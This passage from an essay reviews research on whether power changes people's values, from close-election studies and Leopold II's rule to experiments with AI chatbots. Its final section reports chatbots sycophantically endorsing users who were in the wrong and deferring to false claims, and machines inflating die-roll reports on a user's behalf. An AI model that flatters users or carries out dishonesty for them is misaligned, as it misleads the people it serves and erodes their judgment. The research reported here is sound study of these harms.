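The method fails if candidates can control whether they narrowly win or lose. If some can rig a close count, the narrow winners will include more cheats than the narrow losers, so differences between the groups may have existed before the vote. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups match on traits settled before the vote, such as age and schooling. They also have to consider who agrees to take part, since a bitter loser may refuse.

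Both the winners and the losers in such a comparison sought office, so it shows how office affects people who want it, not how it would affect a random citizen. People who want office are probably the right group to study if people have to compete for control of a superintelligence.

### Office-holders who repay more

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) used this method in Zambia. The researchers recruited politicians, in and out of office, who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election, and had them play behavioural games that measure reciprocity, the habit of repaying what others do for you.

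The best-known game of this kind is the trust game. One player receives, say, 10 coins and sends 6 to a stranger. The experimenter triples those 6 coins to 18, and the stranger decides how many to send back. A stranger who cares only about money keeps all 18. If the stranger returns 9, the first player ends up with 13. In the dictator game used in Lausanne, the person dividing the money owes the other player nothing.

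Holding office made the Zambian politicians more reciprocal. This counts against the view that power simply makes people selfish, which predicts that office-holders would repay less than the candidates they beat. Enemark and colleagues took the result as evidence that officials learn reciprocity in office, rather than that politics recruits people who already practise it. They concluded that institutions, political culture and incentives can shape how leaders behave.

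The comparison rules out selection better than the studies of wealth do, but the change still has several possible explanations. Politicians may come to value repaying favours for its own sake, or they may only be bringing to the game a habit they learned in a job full of bargaining. A salary also makes it easier to afford to be generous, and politicians who face another election have more reason to worry that a fellow player will tell others how they played.

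Like the experiments that compared only high and low power, close elections have no neutral group, because every candidate either won or lost. A candidate who spent his savings on a campaign and lost when his supporters stayed home might become less willing to repay anyone. Holding office could then appear to increase reciprocity even if the winners had not changed.

### Keeping faith and returning bribes

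Becoming more reciprocal can make a politician behave better or worse. A councillor might have promised a village a well in return for its votes, and taken free campaign posters from a builder. If holding office makes him more reciprocal, the village is more likely to get its well, and the builder is more likely to get the contract to dig it, whether or not the builder digs good wells. Enemark and colleagues list both good and bad forms of reciprocity, from trading votes and serving constituents to exchanging public resources for private wealth.

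*Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, by Armand, Coutts and colleagues, used a game in which citizens in northern Mozambique could send bribes to their actual local leaders, and compared the results with the leaders' conduct outside the game. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to reciprocate. The standard trust game captured part of this behaviour. A briber has to trust the official to deliver, since no court will enforce the deal, so a corrupt official who reliably repays trust is a better partner.

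Similar favours seem to have occurred on a larger scale in India. Lehne and colleagues (2017) studied individual contracts in the country's main rural road-building programme and found evidence that politicians had intervened to steer them to favoured contractors.

The trust game can't distinguish the honest councillor from the crooked one, because the repayment takes nothing from anyone outside the game. It would help if the second player could repay the first only with a third person's coins. A politician who honoured trust but respected the public would then repay less than in the ordinary game, while one who was simply loyal to benefactors would repay just as much.

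Politicians do seem to feel such loyalty, not just to act loyal out of self-interest. *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress* (Fong 2023) reports three studies of American legislators. One used a survey and another a lame duck session, when departing members still vote. Legislators repaid past favours even when they were leaving politics and had nothing to gain. The third study, on committee assignments, found that their gratitude was personal, since they voted with their party less often once the leader who had done them the favour left office. Fong concludes that legislators feel the same obligation to repay kindness as most people do. These studies don't show whether politics strengthened that feeling, but the Zambian comparison does.

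Politicians trade favours because they need each other's votes, money and help. Someone who controlled a superintelligence and needed no human helpers would have little reason to learn this habit. They might still feel bound to old friends and early backers, and could reward them at everyone else's expense. Both suggestions go well beyond what a game in Zambia can establish, but they are a reason not to find the result reassuring.

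### What Indian winners gained

Changes in politicians' wealth are another measure of what people do with office. Indian candidates have to declare their assets publicly, so a politician who runs in two elections declares them twice. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, compared winners of state elections with runners-up and found that the winners' assets grew about 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. The difference also held in close elections and was greater in more corrupt states.

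Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner 16 to 28 per cent richer than a runner-up whose wealth did not change. Much of the gain went to the winners with the most power. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues reported that the assets of winners who joined the Council of Ministers grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of non-winners. At that rate, a minister would end a term 1.8 to 3.6 times as rich as a runner-up whose wealth had not changed.

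The earlier version also compared pairs of candidates who ran against each other twice in the same constituency. The advantage of winning was concentrated among incumbents, because the wealth of those who lost then grew slowly. So part of the gap between winners and losers measures what people lose when they leave office, which gives them a motive to stay.

Some of the gain may be legitimate. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, Bhavnani separately estimated from state and national elections that winning increased politicians' assets by 4 to 6 per cent a year, but only 4 to 9 per cent of winners gained more than they could have earned legitimately. Bhavnani calls the results modest and statistically fragile, and they depend on politicians' own declarations. If they are roughly right, a few winners took a lot and many took little or nothing, which does not fit well with the claim that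 office corrupts everyone to a similar degree.

Another weakness of the declarations is that politicians with the most to hide can avoid making a second one by not running again. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that the share of incumbents who dropped out rose by 13 percentage points once disclosure rules applied. Those who stayed were more likely to win, which suggests that voters thought better of the remaining field. If the dropouts had enriched themselves the most, comparing only those who ran again would understate the gains from office.

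Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) studied close elections in Indian districts exposed to foreign investment after the government relaxed its rules in 2005. Winners' assets grew abnormally only if they could influence where civil servants were posted. These politicians can move a compliant official into a post where firms will pay bribes for permits, and then take a share.

Civil servants, who are not elected, show a similar pattern. Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, followed elite Indian officials on fixed salaries through successive posts. After a transfer to an important ministry, the value of an official's assets grew 10 per cent a year faster, and the number of assets 4.4 per cent faster. These officials were already in government, so the kind of person who joins the civil service can't explain the change. However, important ministries may pick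 officials who are on the way up or easy to work with.

In Sweden, winning local office brought no monetary return in either the short or the long run. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, compared candidates who barely won a local seat between 1991 and 2006 with candidates of the same party who barely missed one. Swedish local councillors have fewer favours to sell than Indian ministers, and income records would not show hidden bribes. Still, the contrast suggests that the gains from office depend on the holder's powers and on how closely others watch their use.

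Opportunity therefore explains most of the Indian gains better than value change does. A new minister can grow rich in the first year without wanting money any more than before. But the records can't rule out a change in values, since a Swedish councillor who became greedy but found nothing to take would look the same in them as an honest one. People who controlled a superintelligence would have almost unlimited opportunity, so they could do great damage even if their values stayed the same.

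### Do new managers change?

Personality tests measure what a person is like more directly than bank balances do. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared employees who became supervisors with employees who did not, in two national studies that measured people three times. Human Resources Online describes the data sources as public American and Australian databases.

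These promotions were not random, so the researchers used propensity score matching, which estimates each person's chance of promotion from recorded characteristics and then compares promoted people with unpromoted people who had a similar chance. The method is weaker than a close election because it can match people only on those recorded characteristics. If two clerks have identical records but one is more ambitious, her ambition may both win her the promotion and make her change faster.

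In both studies, new leaders became slightly more conscientious, meaning more organised, dependable and hard-working. This increase seemed to come partly from the greater demands of the job. Their emotional stability did not change significantly. Li and colleagues explain the increase with a theory that personality changes when a new role strongly pressures people to behave in a certain way and makes clear what that way is. According to the theory, others reward suitable behaviour and punish the rest, and after some years it becomes a habit.

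According to this theory, the improvement depends on other people's expectations. A new supervisor has a boss who notices missed deadlines and staff who complain. A controller with secure power would have neither, so the theory gives little reason to expect the same improvement and perhaps some reason to expect the reverse. Li and colleagues cite findings that people became less conscientious after losing a job or retiring.

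The finding itself is uncertain. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running national survey, people became more extraverted and more willing to take risks in the years before they took up leadership positions. Afterward, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, while their self-esteem rose. In a study that took its first measurement just before the promotion, a return to normal could look like an effect of power.

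Conscientiousness also isn't a measure of good values, since a conscientious official can run either a hospital or a secret police force efficiently. Agreeableness, which covers warmth and consideration for others, would be more informative, but Li and colleagues did not predict whether it would rise or fall.

Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele studied something closer to chief executives' aims: the political donations of all 2,198 people who led an S&P 500 company, one of the largest listed firms in America, at any time between 1991 and 2008. When they took the post, and gained much more power, their personal giving jumped by about $4,000 and they gave to more candidates and parties, but their leaning between the parties hardly changed. Donations can serve a company's interests, though, so they are an imperfect guide to private convictions.

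### What a direct test would need

All these people held limited power for limited periods. Politicians facing an election have a reason to behave well whatever their values, and supervisors can be sacked. Games and declarations also record what people do, and people can do the same thing for quite different reasons.

Close elections could replace the imaginary lottery for Dorn's job, with the same tests before, during and after the term. Researchers would recruit both leading candidates in hundreds of races expected to be close. If the winners later differed from the losers, researchers could use the first round of tests to see which group had changed.

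The tests would have to measure people's aims. A candidate who says she is running to bring clean water to her district could secretly divide real money between a water charity and a fund that pays for her own publicity. If she still favored the charity after four years in office, power would not have changed that aim. The researchers could also ask her to sign a binding promise to step down on a fixed date, and see whether she became less willing to do so.

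Timing would help to tell a change of values from a response to incentives, because new incentives apply from the first day, whereas values would probably shift gradually. *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (2021) predicts, for example, that if women enter politics less corrupt than men, their honesty will change more with experience, because political culture is further from what they knew before. The last test would have to wait until the politicians had left office. Fong's departing legislators had no future favours to gain, but they were still in Congress, surrounded by colleagues.

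Detecting a small effect would take about 390 people per group, and so at least 390 close races. If one race in ten is close enough, researchers would need about 3,900 contests, and more to account for the trend in behaviour on each side of a zero vote margin. Studies of official records can be that large. Bastos, for example, used more than 10,000 Brazilian mayoral elections to look for unusual gains in wealth. Persuading thousands of politicians to take repeated private tests of their motives would be much harder, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to decline.

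## Leopold II and other rulers: what long and unchecked rule does

Kings and dictators who ruled for decades with hardly anyone able to stop them are a closer match for people in control of a superintelligence than the Zambian politicians, who could lose their next election. But they are harder to learn from, because nobody gave them power at random and most accounts of their characters come from writers who already knew how their reigns turned out. Researchers have tried to get round these problems by studying a ruler who held two kinds of power at once, and by looking at what happened when rulers died unexpectedly.

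### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa that he never visited. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at the same time under very different systems of government.

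In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitution and an elected parliament. He twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he still needed ministers and legislators to get anything done. During his reign, Belgium gave workers the right to strike, built roads and railways to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 banned the employment of children under twelve. Bueno de Mesquita gives the king much of the credit, perhaps too much. He lists compulsory primary education among Leopold's reforms, for example, but Belgium did not make schooling compulsory until 1914.

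In the Congo, Leopold's agents forced people to collect ivory and later rubber. His private army, the Force Publique, earned low salaries and large commissions on what it delivered. Soldiers beat, maimed or killed villagers who missed their quotas. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and had to bring back severed hands as proof, so they cut off the hands of people who had not rebelled, including children. The Congo exported vast wealth and imported almost nothing but weapons. That imbalance helped the campaigner Edmund Morel expose the system, and in 1908 pressure from abroad and from the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to give up the territory.

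Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo under Leopold. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* estimates that the population fell by ten million, through disease, hunger and fewer births as well as killings. Bueno de Mesquita cites that book and others when he writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed, which leaves out the other causes. No census recorded the population before Leopold's rule, and some historians think it fell by much less.

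Leopold's motives are clearer. He wanted money, though he spent much of it on grand buildings in Belgium and may have wanted it partly for his country. Barbara Emerson, a biographer who is mostly hostile to him, still found a lifelong "benevolent paternalism" in his attitude to the Belgian poor. He had tried to get colonies in several other parts of the world before he got the Congo, and he openly regretted that the Belgian constitution limited his power. He wanted to grow rich from a colony before he had the power to do it, so his case looks more like disinhibition than value change.

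### How many people a ruler has to please

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with a theory that he and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every ruler depends on a group of supporters to stay in power. The ruler can reward them privately, with money and privileges, or provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and peace. Which is cheaper depends on how many supporters there are.

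Suppose a ruler has 100 million francs, which would pay for roads worth 50 francs to each person in the country. If she depends on 1,000 army officers, she can give each of them 100,000 francs, and they would not thank her for roads instead. If she depends on 4 million voters, the same money comes to 25 francs each, and roads are the better offer. With a budget *B*, *N* essential supporters and roads worth *v* to each person, private rewards work better when

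*B* / *N* > *v*

which in this case means when she has fewer than 2 million supporters to please.

The theory also explains why bad rulers can last. An officer who gets 100,000 francs a year could lose all of it by backing a rival who might not need him, so he stays loyal even as the country gets poorer. A voter, by contrast, risks very little by changing sides. Rulers who are free to choose therefore rely on a few supporters and keep many possible replacements for them. Leopold had this freedom in the Congo, and relied on the men with guns. In *Dateline Congo*, a popular version of the argument, Bueno de Mesquita writes that a leader's performance depends on "how many people a leader has to keep happy".

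Leopold's character was the same in both countries, but the countries differed in more than the number of supporters he needed. When he became king, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote, and Belgium did not give all adult men the vote until 1893. The 1889 child labour law therefore helped families who could not vote, and riots and strikes in 1886 probably did more than elections to bring it about. This still supports the idea that rulers behave better when other people can punish them, but those people need not be the ruler's supporters. The Belgian laws are also weak evidence of how Leopold himself behaved under constraint, because parliament passed them.

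The sources of wealth were different too. Soldiers can force villagers to bring in wild rubber, but mines, railways and factories are much harder to run at gunpoint. Even a greedy king therefore had reasons to want healthy Belgian workers. Leopold also never had to see what his agents did in the Congo, and racism made it easier for Europeans to treat Africans as tools.

To test the role of racism, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997 and renamed it Zaire. Mobutu was Congolese, but he too depended on a small circle, stole enormous sums and killed perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. So a ruler doesn't have to be racist to plunder the Congo, but many more people died under Leopold, and racism may be part of the reason. Mobutu also had copper and foreign aid to steal, so we can't use his case to separate the effect of depending on few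 supporters from the effect of easy money.

The Belgian government's takeover in 1908 may be a better test, although Bueno de Mesquita mentions it only briefly. The new rulers were still Europeans on another continent who wanted rubber, but they answered to a parliament. He thinks they ruled badly by modern standards but much better than Leopold had. This test is imperfect too, because campaigners were now watching, and cheap rubber from Asian plantations soon made it less profitable to force people to collect wild rubber.

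Bueno de Mesquita argues that the murderous ruler of the Congo was closest to the real Leopold, because there he could do as he liked. But Leopold may have cared about Belgians and been indifferent to Africans, in which case his conduct in both countries reflected his real values. That would also be worrying, because someone who controlled a superintelligence might likewise be kind to the people they identified with and ruthless towards everyone else. We can't tell from comparing his rule in the two countries whether owning the Congo changed what Leopold wanted, because the Belgian constitution would have hidden most signs of a change at home.

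According to Bueno de Mesquita, Leopold and Mobutu each lost the Congo once people learned he was dying, because supporters desert a ruler who will soon be unable to pay them. Someone with an obedient superintelligence might need no supporters, and Bueno de Mesquita's theory barely covers such a ruler. Under the theory, rulers can spend whatever is left after paying their supporters on good works. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who seem to have been civic-minded, but he thinks such people are rare. He adds that others who wanted to help the poor, such as Mao Zedong, had disastrous ideas about how to do it. A controller with no supporters to pay would have everything left to spend, and how they spent it would depend entirely on what they wanted and understood.

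### Do rulers get worse with time?

Leopold's two reigns overlapped, so they don't show how a ruler changes over the years. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) estimated how economic growth varied with a ruler's years in office, using annual data from 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. They adjusted for factors such as investment, trade and schooling.

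Papaioannou and van Zanden found that each extra year in office was associated with 0.13 percentage points less growth per year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.21. After twenty years, this adds up to 2.6 points less growth a year, compared with average growth in income per person of only about 1.6 per cent a year in the countries studied. Longer rule was also associated with higher inflation and less democratic institutions. The effect on growth was smaller when they added Latin American countries, and they found no clear effect in oil producers, where the price of oil matters more than who is in charge.

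These figures might reflect which rulers survive more than what long rule does to them. Suppose half of all new rulers are reformers, whose countries grow by 3 per cent a year and who leave after five years, and half are looters, whose countries don't grow and who stay for twenty-five. Average growth is 1.5 per cent in the first five years of rule and zero from the sixth year on, when only looters remain. Growth falls with time in office even though no ruler has changed. Bueno de Mesquita's theory predicts something like this, because rulers who need only a few supporters can govern badly and still last.

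Papaioannou and van Zanden's method removes lasting differences between countries, but not differences between rulers of the same country. They also assumed that the economy did not affect how long a ruler stayed in office. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because an economic collapse can bring down an incompetent ruler early while more capable ones stay in office.

Comparing rulers with their earlier selves would be better. Papaioannou and van Zanden plot national income under four long-serving rulers: Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Ivory Coast, Mobutu, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. Most of the countries did fairly well at first, and then their incomes fell dramatically. But these are selected examples, and Gaddafi's good years owed a lot to high oil prices in the 1970s.

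Even a ruler who clearly got worse may have had the same values all along. Bueno de Mesquita points out that autocrats are most likely to lose power in their first year or two, which gives them a reason to govern well until they are safe. A dictator who becomes crueller in his third year may only have stopped pretending. The controllers of a superintelligence could also behave well in the first months because they feel insecure, and observers could mistake this for good values.

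### What happens when rulers die

A ruler's death from a heart attack or in a plane crash can be unrelated to the economy. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War, in countries with good enough data. It leaves out assassinations, which may happen because a country is already in trouble. For each death, it compares economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after.

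Growth always varies, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. It did. The variance of the changes was 1.31 times what ordinary fluctuations would produce. Jones and Olken turned this ratio, *J*, into an estimate of how much leaders matter:

effect of leader quality = √((*J* − 1) × *σ*² / *T*)

Here *σ* is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five years on each side of the death. The result is √(0.31 × 36 / 5), or about 1.5. If one leader's quality is unrelated to the next's, a leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect for leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the ruler.

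Some of the changes in growth were very large. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. However, *Leader Value Added* points out that the method shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular one. Machel, for example, governed during a civil war, which may also have contributed to the decline.

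Growth did not change on average after a leader died, and the average rise of 0.4 points after an autocrat's death was too small to distinguish from chance. So unchecked power made a country's growth depend more on who ruled, for better or worse. Since an autocrat's successor is often another autocrat, this comparison doesn't show how autocracy compares with democracy.

Fast growth is also a poor guide to a ruler's values. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) compares how well governments served their people's wider, long-term development, and finds that a larger share of democracies than of autocracies meets any given standard. Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so judging by growth alone makes autocracy look like a gamble that sometimes succeeds. The most likely reason some autocracies grew rapidly is that growth suited the people in charge.

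Jones and Olken also used the deaths to test Acton's claim. If rulers get worse the longer they stay, growth should improve most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. Jones and Olken found no such pattern. This seems to contradict Papaioannou and van Zanden, but 57 deaths may be too few to settle the matter. If each year in office really lowers growth by 0.13 points, and these leaders' tenures varied about as much as those in the African and Near Eastern data, the study had only about an even chance of finding the pattern. Its result is a good reason to doubt that the effect is much larger than Papaioannou and van Zanden estimated, but not to think that there is no effect.

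### The hubris syndrome

In *The dictator effect* (2014), the article that followed their working paper, Papaioannou and van Zanden blamed the decline partly on changes in dictators' personalities. Growth figures can't show whether a personality has changed, but David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, has tried to answer that question by studying the lives of individual leaders.

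In 2009, Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a condition called hubris syndrome, which Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, describes as a form of acquired personality disorder. According to Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, it appears after someone has held substantial power for some time, and it is likely to fade once the power is gone. Owen and Davidson list fourteen signs, including contempt for others, excessive self-confidence and loss of contact with reality. Five of them do not appear in the standard criteria for other personality disorders:

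- confusing oneself with one's nation or organisation
- using the royal "we"
- an unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one
- restless and impulsive action
- being so sure of one's moral rightness that cost and practicality cease to matter

A leader needs at least three of the fourteen signs, including at least one of these five, and must have no history of major depression.

This test is easy to meet. If a biographer found each sign in one politician out of five, and the signs occurred independently, about 47 per cent of politicians would have hubris syndrome. In practice the signs probably tend to occur in the same people, which would lower the figure, but readers of political memoirs will recognise several of them.

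Owen's main cases were George W. Bush and Tony Blair, especially their decision to invade Iraq without planning properly for the aftermath. Russell thought it too soon to judge them and discussed two older cases. David Lloyd George was a conciliatory war leader who came out of the First World War as a hero, then began to meddle in his ministers' work and spend his time at international conferences. Richard Nixon won re-election by a landslide in 1972 and resigned over Watergate less than two years later. But Nixon's staff organised the Watergate break-in before that victory, and his mental state was at its worst when he was about to lose office, so fear of losing power could explain his case at least as well as the effects of having it.

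The bigger problem is that the diagnosis is circular. A psychiatrist reading about Blair already knows how the Iraq war went. Blair's confidence looks like hubris because the war went badly, and the hubris then seems to explain why it did. The same confidence would have looked like courage if the war had succeeded. Freedman, in *Mental states and political decisions*, notes that bad decisions often have explanations other than mental impairment and argues, using Kennedy and the Shah of Iran as examples, that people judge decision-making by its results. Russell proposed replacing the list of signs with a judgement about whether a leader is making unwise and risky decisions that harm the people he represents. That would make the circularity worse, because the bad decisions would become part of the diagnosis. MacSuibhne, in *What makes “a new mental illness”?*, questions whether describing a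 new mental illness identifies something that exists or creates it. He considers out-of-control leaders a political problem, not a medical one.

Later researchers looked for firmer evidence in leaders' speech. In 2014, Peter Garrard and colleagues, including Owen, compared Blair and Margaret Thatcher, whom they regarded as hubristic, with John Major, whom they did not. Blair and Thatcher said "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did. Counting words is more objective than reading biographies, but the researchers had classified the three leaders beforehand, and using "we" was already one of the signs of hubris. A prime minister may also say "we" because she is speaking for a government. Other researchers have since trained computer programs to tell hubristic speech from ordinary speech, but those programs learn from examples that people have labelled.

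A fairer test would compare private letters and unscripted interviews from many leaders, before and after they took office, with those from politicians who never reached the top. Raters would score them without knowing the person, the date, or how things turned out. If signs of hubris faded once leaders left office, that would not amount to value change, but the signs would be permanent in controllers who never gave up their power.

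### Bad information, fear and changed aims

Gaddafi took power in 1969 as a young reformer, but by 2011 he had come to represent the kind of abuses he had once opposed. His knowledge, fears and aims could all have changed over those 42 years, and a change in any one of them could have made him govern worse.

Papaioannou and van Zanden, drawing on the economist Ronald Wintrobe, describe how a dictator's information gets worse. Officials hide bad news from a ruler who can ruin them, and they profess loyalty whether or not they feel it. The ruler knows this, so he trusts nobody and gradually replaces independent colleagues with relatives and flatterers. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials reported record harvests while millions of people starved. A superintelligence could largely solve this problem by measuring harvests directly, or make it worse by flattering controllers who no longer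 depended on any human who might tell them the truth.

Fear also harms government because a ruler who expects a coup pays the soldiers first, gets rid of capable rivals and has little reason to build anything that takes ten years to bring benefits. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who expects to stay leaves people enough to produce more next year, while one who is about to move on takes everything. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that dictators change from the first kind to the second as they age. Secure control of a superintelligence, along with a much longer life, would remove this reason to plunder. But it would also remove the need for other people's consent, which restrained Leopold in Belgium and eventually forced him to give up the Congo. If several people shared control and any of them could use the system to shut out the rest, they might fear each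 other more than dictators fear their generals.

The evidence that long rule changes a ruler's aims is the weakest of the three. Leopold wanted a profitable colony before he had one, either greed or ignorance could explain the growth figures, and the hubris diagnoses depend too much on hindsight. Rulers' aims may still change, since bad information and fear have always been present and may have hidden any change. The clearest evidence would be a ruler who had accurate information and nothing to fear, and who still became more selfish or cruel over the years. No such ruler has existed, and if the controller of a superintelligence were the first, nobody else would have the power to intervene.

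## People with a compliant AI: flattery and delegated wrongdoing

Nobody has yet had an obedient superintelligence, but many people now ask chatbots for advice and give them work. Experiments on these people are the only direct evidence of how an obliging AI affects the person it serves. Because the participants had no real power over anyone, the experiments separate the effects of having an adviser that always obeys from the other effects of controlling a superintelligence.

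### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026; preprint 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time on average. They also endorsed harmful acts, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto new work, in 47 per cent of the replies that took a side.

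The researchers picked only posts with a guilty verdict, which fixed the human approval rate at zero. A careful human adviser would side with some of those posters too, so 51 per cent exaggerates the gap. But the models also approved much more often than people did on ordinary requests for advice, where human advisers endorsed the asker's actions 39 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

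| | Imagined quarrel (1) | Imagined quarrel (2) | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Approval made people feel more in the right by | 2.07 points | 1.55 points | 1.03 points |
| Approval made people less willing to make amends by | 1.34 points | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

For the real quarrels, the published intervals imply an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.6 for feeling right and 0.26 for making amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had approved. People also rated the approving chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They trusted a reply more when told that a human had written it, but its flattery influenced them no more than when they thought it came from an AI.

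Like the donut studies of power, these experiments have no middle group. They compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so criticism making people doubt themselves could explain part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often mistook neutral replies for approval.

### Flattery compared with neutral advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the researchers had also worked on the *Science* paper, so this isn't independent work. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Flattery did not make them blame the other person more or see that person's perspective less. Neither measure is the same as willingness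 to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it adds to the suspicion that disapproval explains part of the earlier gap.

The same team ran the longest of these experiments. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked to an assigned chatbot every other day about their personal lives or were in a control group without one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one did not reduce intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01) or make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person (*d* = 0.06). It may have made them rate themselves slightly more favourably against particular people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

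Flattery made people less satisfied with their dealings with others, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. This shift appeared early and then persisted, so there is little evidence that the effects of flattery keep building up.

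The null results on humility and self-regard are mildly reassuring, but three weeks is a short time for a person's values to change. The participants also had friends who could tell them they were being unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such relationships limit the harm a flattering chatbot does, but someone who controlled a superintelligence might have few people left who dared to disagree.

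Flattery may also affect political opinions. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot could leave people with more extreme political views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, an ordinary model drew people on both sides of a question slightly towards the middle, while a more sycophantic version left them no different from a control group, so flattery removed the moderating effect without making people more extreme.

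Recognising an AI's flattery may not weaken its influence on a controller. People can recognise flattery when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others (*d* = 2.32). Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the intervals leave room for a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

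Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to flatter, and models sold today may do it less. The scores that developers publish don't show whether they do. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, reports how often its chatbot deferred to a user who suggested a wrong answer, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen. The rate was 7 per cent for Grok 4 and 19 and 23 per cent for the two versions of Grok 4.1. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.04 per cent, but on a different internal test, so it can't be compared with the earlier rates. Both tests concern facts, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured approval of people's conduct. A model could reject every false claim about chemistry and still assure a man who had lied to his sister that he did what was best for him.

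### Ten rolls of a die

An obliging AI can also do wrong on someone's behalf. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature*, studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen, and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls were the same for everyone:

6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 35

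An honest person therefore earned 35 cents. Someone who reported a six every time earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others wrote a rule for how the machine should report each number, so to cheat they had to specify, for example, that a one should become a six. A third group chose the machine's training data from three sets of past reports: one honest, one that sometimes inflated the rolls, and one that was all sixes. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". If they chose a middle position, the machine altered rolls at random until the total reached a target between 35 and 60.

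| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The figure for the dial uses a slightly harsh standard, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as a cheat. But the pattern also appeared in the reported totals, and when the researchers relabelled the dial so that its honest end meant giving no priority to profit. They ran the experiment again with 801 people and let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty fell in the same way.

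The dial was assigned at random, so people in all four groups presumably wanted the extra 25 cents about equally. The dial also hid nothing from the researchers, who knew the true rolls in every group. Köbis and colleagues think it let people profit from a lie without having to state it, so they felt less dishonest. That would mean the dial weakened people's inhibitions without changing their values.

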